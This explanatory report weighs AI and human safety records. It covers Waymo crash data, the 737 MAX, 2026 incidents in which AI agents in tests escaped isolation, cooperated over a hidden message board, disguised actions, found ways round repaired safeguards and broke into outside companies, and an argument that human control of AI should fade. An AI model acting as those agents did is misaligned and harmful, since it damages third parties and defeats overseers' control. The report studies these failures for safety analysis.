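The best evidence comes from driverless cars and is favourable. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar city streets. The record elsewhere is worse or much harder to interpret. Two Boeing airliners crashed after an automatic function did what it was designed to do, and in 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of organisations unrelated to their work. People also made serious mistakes in these cases, so it is hard to say how much of the harm to attribute to the machines.

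### Waymo's crash record

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million miles its cars drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts its cars' crashes regardless of who was at fault, and estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

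| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer | 85–99% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer | 79–85% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer | 77–85% fewer |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates. The intervals are rough and account for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the estimate for human drivers.

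Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 2 that involved no other road user instead of 72. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can't do much about a driver who hits it from behind, though it can make such a crash more likely by braking unexpectedly. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so its figures don't show how many of these crashes its cars could have avoided.

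At the overall rates in the table, Waymo's cars would have to replace each human-driven mile with more than five of their own to cancel out the reduction in injury crashes, which seems unlikely.

### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo is assessing its own product, so it matters how the company's researchers calculated the human benchmark. They started with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the cars used, which excluded freeways. They then gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

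The last adjustment makes Waymo's comparison with human drivers only slightly more favourable. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and also heavily favours Waymo.

Independent researchers at IIHS, an insurer-funded institute, have reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

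The institute's results varied more between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. The researchers had to judge which Waymo crashes a person would have reported. If they excluded too many, Waymo looks safer than it is. But people fail to report about half of all crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

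Waymo's cars are newer than most, but this explains little of their lower rate of injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features. However, the insurer Swiss Re did the study together with Waymo.

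None of these studies compares Waymo with a sober, attentive driver. Human averages include people who drink, speed or look at their phones, and nobody knows how many miles they drive while doing so. Someone who never does any of these things would probably gain less from switching to a Waymo than the averages suggest.

A crash rate also leaves out some kinds of harm, such as the delay to an ambulance held up by stalled cars during the San Francisco blackout. Remote agents sometimes advise the driverless cars, so the crash record reflects the performance of both. The record also comes from cities with little or no snow.

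The result may not apply to other driverless cars. The car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe was also driving itself, though with a person on board to supervise it. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Waymo's former rival Cruise, but couldn't calculate a rate because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report crashes to the federal government. Its results fit the pattern in Waymo's data, but a mix of crash types can't show that any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

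### Why deaths are harder to compare

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. At the US rate for 2007, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to between three and four deaths, so a single bad crash could change the result. The national rate also includes highways and country roads, which makes it a poor benchmark for cars on city streets.

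Combining deaths with serious injuries gives more events to count but can hide a difference between the two. Waymo had three crashes in the combined category. If all three had been fatal, it would have had about as many fatal crashes as expected at the national rate, despite having 95% fewer serious crashes overall. The count could also rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

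There are also reasons to expect fewer deaths. Waymo designs its cars to obey the speed limit, and they don't get drunk or distracted. The company also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the manufacturer's own simulation, which covers only crashes that human drivers had and not any new kinds that automated cars may have.

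### The Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic function called MCAS introduced a new way for the Boeing 737 MAX to crash. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they made the nose rise too easily. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS was conventional automation that followed a rule engineers had written.

The rule depended on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

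On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had calibrated it wrongly, according to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's accident investigators. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

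Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the US aviation regulator's approval. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the symptoms of an MCAS failure as a familiar kind of tail malfunction and respond within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

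The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But their report to the mechanics left out important details, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. The Ethiopian crew knew about the first accident and also switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

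Several design decisions had made MCAS dangerous. In an early version, it moved the tail only slightly, and only if a second measurement also indicated a steep manoeuvre. Boeing later made each movement about four times as large and removed the need for the second measurement, so that MCAS would also work at low speed. A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, because the software enabled it only on those with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but put off fixing it.

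MCAS responded to the reading it received as its designers had specified. Boeing's safety case relied on the pilots to correct it, but Boeing hadn't given them the knowledge they needed. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once each time they showed the nose was too high.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

AI agents can take harmful actions that engineers didn't specify. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got online, cooperated with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

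Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that roughly 1,200 of them sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents joined the attack.

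Many of the agents on the board had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating but, according to their written reasoning, assumed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

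OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the attack. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

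OpenAI had made this easier by running the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and it had missed earlier signs of trouble. Agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another in May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. In early July, heavy use by the agents brought down an internal system. Security staff repaired it and closed some of the weaknesses, but the managers in charge of the response didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several of these signs.

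Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the break-in the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that they found out when they asked for the stolen login details to be cancelled and learned that this had already happened.

METR's exact figures are uncertain. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated also contained actions that the agents had disguised, though only on a small scale. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and let the company remove confidential information. The two reports agree on the main events, but OpenAI drew partly on METR's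 work, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. The prompts said that the models had no internet access and that everything was a simulation, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

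One model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

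In July, Anthropic considered this mostly an operational failure, a reasonable first reading because its staff had given the models false information. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from their writing alone. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

Anthropic changed its view mainly because of experiments with Mythos 5, whose written reasoning had repeatedly included the claim that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it was shown. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned the possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier history, were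 much more likely to identify it as coming from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task and that it had acted recklessly.

The experiments also undermined some of the good news Anthropic reported in July, that the research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real target. When researchers reran that part of the incident, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

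Anthropic's revised account is fairly credible because it is less flattering to the company than the first one. But Anthropic is still assessing its own models, and it couldn't find a single root cause in their training. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Britain's AI Security Institute has also reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not yet assessed that incident.

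The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the problem lay in the supply chain for tests, because all four incidents happened in tests built by one outside company. This explains well how the models got online, and the incidents are a clear example of a common-cause failure. But it doesn't explain why one model dismissed the evidence that its targets were real, or why another recognised a real company and attacked it anyway.

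### How many incidents have there been?

Lists of incidents are growing, but they can't be used to calculate an accident rate. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers went against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The security company Manifold has collected 59 public reports of agents taking harmful actions their operators didn't intend, from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of these fully disclosed the root cause, and companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident.

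Calculating a rate also requires a count of the occasions when something could have gone wrong. For Waymo's cars, miles driven provide that count. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and confirmed only the same four incidents, which involved seven runs. But dividing seven by 481 million would be misleading, because many of those transcripts came from work where the model had no internet access or no reason to attack anything.

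The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) describes a newer case, in which an agent got into non-public files on a statistics website, though investigators found no patient records among them. Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) mentions another, in which an agent altered an outside organisation's database.

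Some attacks shouldn't be counted as accidents. The analytics company Chainalysis said in October that an outsider had used AI agents to break into its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After "Offensive Agentic" Security Incident*, so a person directed the AI in that case. It is less certain whether a person directed the attacks described in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), because an agent can carry out every step without help and still be working for a person who chose the target.

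None of these agents ran physical equipment, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about factories and chemical plants. The public record for plants is limited, since the Yokkaichi announcements include no accident counts and the Swedish timber kiln was only a simulation. So few plants use learned controllers that even a record with no serious accidents would prove little.

### Malfunction, bad specification or unauthorised aim

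A machine can cause harm because it malfunctions, because it correctly follows a bad specification, or because it pursues an aim that nobody authorised. Most of the cases above combine at least one of these with a human mistake:

| Case | Closest type | What the machine did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Malfunction | Failed to predict a pedestrian's path | Uber left one driver to supervise, and she looked at her phone |
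| 737 MAX | Bad specification | Followed its rule after a sensor gave a false reading | Boeing relied on one sensor and didn't tell pilots about MCAS |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Bad specification, followed recklessly | Attacked a company it had identified as real | Staff left the internet connection open and set no limits on targets |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Between bad specification and unauthorised aim | Dismissed evidence that the systems were real | The same mistakes |
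| OpenAI | Unauthorised aim | Attacked an outside company to learn about the scorer | Staff set impossible tasks, weakened safeguards and missed warnings |

The boundaries are often unclear. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written database entry that isn't the OECD's official view, classifies Anthropic's incidents as a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. But the models worked well enough to break into real companies, and the misconfiguration was a human mistake.

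Even the OpenAI case only partly involved an unauthorised aim. OpenAI wanted its agents to score well, and its training rewarded them for it, but nobody authorised them to attack another company to do so. Some agents went beyond that aim and stopped working on their own tasks to gain access and information that might be useful to the group. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents.

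Different types of failure need different safeguards. A second sensor protects against a broken one, and a careful review can catch a bad rule before anyone uses it. These faults don't adapt to the safeguard, but OpenAI's agents looked for a way around theirs and found another way to communicate within days of the repair. A safety layer that has protected against accidental faults for years may therefore give much less protection against an AI agent trying to complete a task that the layer blocks.

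Harm from human error and harm from machines can't be totalled separately and compared, because the same incident can have both causes. In Anthropic's simulated recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that the results may not carry over to real systems. If they did, Mythos 5 would cause harm in about 80 of 100 runs with the internet connection left open. Using a newer model would prevent about 50 of those cases, and closing the connection would prevent all 80.

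Blaming the machine for those 50 harmful runs and people for all 80 would give a total of 130, when there were only 80. Bad drivers and bad roads overlap in the same way as causes of crashes. Counting each run once would avoid this, but someone would have to label each of the 50 as either human error or machine error, and either label would leave out a mistake the company needs to fix.

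## How much evidence would show that autonomous operation is safer?

The amount of evidence needed depends mostly on how rare the accidents are. A few million miles of driving can show that driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but a single chemical plant could run for centuries without showing that its AI controller causes fewer explosions than human operators would. Faults that affect many plants at once are even harder to rule out, because running more plants adds almost no evidence about them.

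### The rule of three

If there are no failures in n attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If each attempt has a chance p of failing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At a higher failure rate, a record with no failures would be less than 5% likely, so statisticians treat 3/n as the 95% upper limit.

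The controller at Yokkaichi ran for 840 hours in its 35-day test. Assuming nothing dangerous happened, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous events is 3/840 per hour, or one in 280 hours. A controller that caused a dangerous event every 12 days would be intolerable, but it would still have a 5% chance of getting through the test without one. Other evidence, such as the simulator work and the six months in which operators checked the controller's advice, gives good reason to think it is much safer than that, but the 840 hours add little to that evidence.

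Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years for one plant. The four years of operation that ENEOS Materials reports would show only that the rate is below about one failure in 16 months, even if the controller ran continuously. A single failure would raise the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the hours of operation, so the plant would need 541 years instead of 342.

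*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Similarly, a plant that records only explosions can report a year without incidents even if it had a dozen near misses.

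### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, applied similar reasoning to software that people's lives depend on. They took as their example a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait:

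| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli note that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Programmers normally fix faults as they find them, but the bugs that remain are rarer and take longer to show up. Butler and Finelli looked at one program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its first six bugs were removed. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

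These results have held up well. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that this testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability.

Most comparisons with people don't need a standard this high. In the nuclear method described earlier, an operator has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a simple action wrong, so 3,000 correct actions in a row would be decent evidence that a machine is at least as good. It is therefore fairly easy to test whether AI makes fewer everyday mistakes than people, though finding out whether it causes fewer disasters is very hard.

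### How many miles?

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a single death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

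Waymo's cars had driven almost that far by June 2026, but Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and a single death would increase the distance needed.

Showing that the cars are safer takes much longer than this minimum because real cars will have some crashes. The second row below assumes that the cars are 20% safer and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Miles needed to show that | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
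|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than people's, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The number of miles needed to show that autonomous cars are safer depends heavily on how much safer they are. If the cars were 5% better on deaths, proving it would take 215 billion miles. An 82% improvement, like the one in Waymo's injury crashes, would take about 6 million miles to prove at the national injury rate. Kalra and Paddock were right that test-driving can't settle the question of deaths before cars go on sale, but their most discouraging figures apply to cars that are only slightly better than people.

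The death rate for human drivers also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because car makers improved their designs. A driverless car 20% safer than the drivers of 1994 would therefore have been more dangerous than the drivers of 2013. A study that takes decades would compare driverless cars with people who drove very different cars.

### Why a good record may not carry over

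The rule of three assumes that the future will resemble the past. Updates break this assumption because a retrained controller may behave differently from the one that built up the record. If engineers retrain it every six months, each version has at most six months of evidence of its own. Evidence from earlier versions can still count when the change is small and engineers can test what it affects, but engineers often can't predict everything that retraining will change.

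Operating conditions also change. The test at Yokkaichi took place in winter, so it gave no evidence about how the controller would perform in August. The later years of operation provided some evidence about this, but they can't show how well the controller would work with a raw material that the plant has never used.

Selective deployment is harder to spot. Suppose people and an AI controller each have one dangerous event per 100,000 hours in calm weather and one per 1,000 hours in storms. If the company uses the AI only in calm weather and hands the plant to its operators when a storm arrives, the AI's record will look 100 times better than theirs. Even an honest company could do this, since it makes sense to start with the easy work.

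### What other tests can add

Kalra and Paddock recommend adding other methods to test-driving, including simulation. Simulation is especially suited to slow processes because a computer can simulate years of decisions in days. Suppose a controller makes one decision every 15 minutes. It would make 12 million decisions in three million hours of operation, and a simulator that took a tenth of a second for each would finish in two weeks. Butler and Finelli accept that very slow systems can be tested this way, but warn that such systems tend to need more computing for each decision and that someone must also determine whether each decision was right.

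Two weeks in a simulator would not replace 342 years in a plant, because the simulator includes only the faults its designers thought of. If it leaves out a kind of corrosion, 12 million good decisions are no evidence that the system would handle that corrosion safely. Simulation is therefore better for finding faults than for proving that there are none.

Counting near misses and minor accidents gives results sooner because they are more common. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would require only about a million miles. He argued that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal. The proposal is sensible, but it assumes that minor events turn into serious ones as often as before. If one in 100 near misses at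 a plant leads to an accident under human control and one in ten does under AI control, the AI could halve the number of near misses and still cause five times as many accidents.

Testing components separately can save even more time. Suppose the AI controller lets the pressure rise dangerously at most once in 1,000 hours, and an independent shutdown system fails at most once in 1,000 attempts. An accident requires both failures, so it would happen at most once in a million hours. The company could support the first claim with four months of trouble-free operation and the second with 3,000 successful test shutdowns. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the faults that make the controller fail don't also disable the shutdown system.

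Companies also know something about a machine's safety before they switch it on. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticises Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything about a car except how many miles it has driven without accidents. No company would put a car on the road without taking many precautions, so the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence the company already has.

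Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a controller causes one dangerous event per million hours, but think there is a 10% chance that they have made a serious mistake and it causes one per 1,000 hours. After 3,000 hours without a dangerous event, they can be 99.4% sure of the lower rate. If they had started at 50%, they would have reached only 95%, so the result depends heavily on how good their earlier evidence was. The example also leaves out the rates in between, such as one event per 20,000 hours, which 3,000 hours without an event can't rule out.

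### One update, 8.5 million computers

A common-cause failure can make all of these methods unreliable, because one fault can make many machines with excellent individual records fail together. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a company whose software protects computers from attack, sent out an update that made Windows computers crash. The update was available for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). It affected an estimated 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

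CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company added a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, although the program that read the rules received only 20 values. The first rules and the test rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to look for the missing value. In July, CrowdStrike released a rule that needed the 21st value, and the program tried to read data that wasn't there. An automatic checker had approved the rule because the checker also expected 21 values.

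The software's trouble-free record gave no warning of this crash. If even a tenth of those computers had been running the software since February, they would have logged about 3 billion hours without it. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of one crash per billion hours, but nothing in that time tested the 21st field. This was ordinary software with a simple mistake, and CrowdStrike says the faulty file was separate from its AI models. Engineers would find it much harder to locate a similar gap in a learned controller.

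The damage spread quickly and took much longer to repair. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals by checking from outside whether their systems responded. At least 239 of the affected services directly involved patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to scans. Technicians had to repair each computer by hand. In one of the two sets of measurements, 58% of services recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than two days. The study didn't measure whether any patients came to harm.

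CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. If it had sent this one to 1% of the computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release works well for a fault that appears at once, but much less well for one triggered by an unusual event, because the update may reach every machine before that event occurs.

Buying software from different suppliers gives less protection than one might expect. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them. If the failures had been unrelated, any two versions would have failed on the same input about once in 2 million. Versions failed together far more often than would be expected by chance, apparently because separate programmers find the same parts of a problem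 difficult.

Ordinary testing may not reveal such a connection. Suppose two programs make a dangerous mistake together once in 10 million hours on average. There is a 92% chance that they could run side by side for a century without doing so, and their owner might conclude that their failures were unrelated.

The experiment used conventional programs from decades ago, so it can't show how often today's AI models fail together. But if separately written programs share mistakes, companies that all use the same model will probably share more of them. Even if a thousand companies each have their own operators, equipment and safety manager, they count as one company when assessing the risk of a fault in the model they share.

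### A thousand plants with one controller

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 1,000 plants, and human operators cause one severe accident per plant every 1,000 years, so there is one a year in total. The plants then install the same AI controller. It cuts ordinary accidents to 0.1 a year, but it has a hidden fault that would cause an accident at all 1,000 plants at once. If the chance of this happening in any year is q, then

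expected accidents per year = 0.1 + 1,000 × q

The AI is worse than people if q is greater than 0.0009, or about once in 1,100 years.

| Chance of the shared fault per year | Expected accidents per year with AI | Chance that it never appears in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 99.7% |
| 0.0009 | 1.0 | 97% |
| 0.002 | 2.1 | 94% |

In the last row, the AI is more than twice as dangerous as people. But there is a 94% chance that its first 30 years would look excellent, with about three accidents instead of 30.

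The benefit would be easy to confirm. A thousand plants build up 1,000 years of experience every year, so after three years without an accident, the owners could conclude that the ordinary accident rate was lower than before. Confirming that the shared fault is rare enough would take 3/0.0009, or more than 3,300 trouble-free years, because the fault strikes all the plants or none, so a year of operation at all 1,000 counts as only one year of evidence.

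Using ten unrelated controllers, each at 100 plants, would not change the expected number of accidents if each controller had the same chance of a hidden fault. There would be ten times as many possible disasters, each a tenth of the size. It would still be a good idea, because the worst case would be much smaller and the first failure would warn everyone else. The owners would also collect evidence ten times as fast, though they would still need more than 300 years.

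Independent shutdown systems help more. If they worked at 99% of the plants, the shared fault would cause ten accidents instead of 1,000. The AI would then be worse than people only if the fault appeared more often than once in 11 years, and the owners could rule that out after about 33 years without the fault. The shutdown systems would have to be separate from the controller and get their software updates separately.

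The example is unfair to AI in one respect, because it assumes that people never fail together. Operators at many plants can learn from the same mistaken manual or work for the same careless management. But they are less likely to all act on the mistake at the same time, so the other plants have a chance to stop after the first accident.

Waiting for better evidence also has risks. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* points out that widely used autonomous cars would cover more miles, learn faster and become safer sooner. In the invented example, delaying the AI for ten years would lead to nine more accidents if it had no shared fault. If the chance of the fault were 0.002 a year, the same delay would prevent 11 accidents on average. Ten years of operation would be unlikely to reveal which case was true, so the owners would learn more by spending the time looking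 for shared faults and testing the shutdowns.

### What a fair comparison must fix

A company can make either people or AI look safer by choosing what to compare, so it should choose the comparison before it sees the results.

| What to fix | What the company should do | How the comparison can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Count the whole job, including start-ups and emergencies | People keep the hard tasks and get the blame for them |
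| Conditions | Compare the same weather, materials and equipment | New machines compete with people using old ones |
| Severity | Decide in advance how much worse one kind of accident is than another | Fewer spoiled batches hide a greater risk of explosion |
| Recoverability | Record how long repairs take and what nobody can repair | An hour's fault counts as an hour, though the repairs take days |
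| Who bears the harm | Count neighbours, workers and customers as well as the owner | The owner saves money while others take on the risk |

A company deciding whether to automate should compare AI with the human crew it could have, as well as the one it has now. If the current crew is tired and poorly equipped, better alarms, more training or a second person on the night shift might improve safety as much as AI would, at lower cost. The company should also count the accidents that operators prevent.

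Severity is difficult because people disagree about how to weigh it. In expected deaths, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 1,000 accidents that each kill one, but the single accident could overwhelm hospitals and destroy a town. Someone who gives extra weight to disasters will demand stronger evidence about shared faults than someone who only adds up deaths. More data can't settle this disagreement, so the company should show the result under both views.

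The last row of the table matters even when total harm falls. The CrowdStrike outage delayed care for patients, most of whom had probably never heard of the software. An AI controller that halves injuries among a plant's workers and doubles the risk to the town next door may still reduce total harm, but the town's residents would have good reason to object.

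## Is autonomous AI a greater danger than people directing AI?

Which is the greater danger depends on quantities nobody has measured. Autonomous AI is more dangerous if its aims are likely to be unacceptable and people couldn't undo what it did, while people directing AI are more dangerous if it would let a few of them take power and keep it. Accident records don't help much with either possibility. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but nobody can predict from their record what would happen if AI systems ran most of an economy, or if one person commanded all of those systems.

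### The case for autonomous AI

Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry?* that human control of AI-driven industry will naturally diminish or become obsolete. They also argue that autonomous AI is a smaller risk than AI controlled by flawed, short-sighted and biased people, if it has aligned incentives and layered governance, in which AI systems regulate themselves and outside bodies oversee them.

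They expect human control to fade because AI abilities are growing faster than human ones, and because people who rely on AI tend to lose their skills. AI agents are also learning to direct other agents. When an agent can divide up a task, choose its tools and judge the results, people need only set broad limits, audit the work or veto it, often after the agents have done most of it.

In a supplement to the article, Terziyan and colleagues support the second claim by comparing human control of AI to central economic planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people, and no central office can collect it and act on it efficiently. A supervisor has a similar problem with an AI system that receives more data than she does and receives it sooner. Markets also encouraged new ideas and kept spare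 capacity that helped them survive shocks, while planned economies were often efficient but fragile. Terziyan and colleagues follow the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that several overlapping authorities can govern more resiliently than one, and they don't want an unregulated market in AI.

An obedient AI system can also be a tool of repression. Terziyan and colleagues cite research that found police in China bought more facial-recognition technology after protests. They also cite research on 91 autocracies, which found that protests were less likely when governments used more digital repression. An AI system that could refuse orders would be less useful to a dictator.

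The strongest form of the argument is that people will lose control whatever they do, and that until then their control will often serve whoever gives the orders. If so, it would be better to build AI that governs itself well than to depend on supervisors who can't keep up.

### Does the evidence support it?

The article's main figure compares two futures. If people restrict AI, human ability rises slowly but may not keep up with the world's problems. If they set it free, AI solves the problems while human ability declines. The slopes of the curves reflect the researchers' judgement rather than a fit to data. In the supplement, they call the figure a "conceptual distillation" of other studies.

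The studies of human ability are too short to establish a long-term decline. They include the Polish colonoscopy study and a trial with about 1,000 Turkish high-school students. A plain chatbot raised the students' practice scores by 48%, but they later did 17% worse without it than students who had never had one. A version designed as a tutor raised practice scores by 127%, with no significant loss afterwards. So even in the short term, the harm depended on the tool's design.

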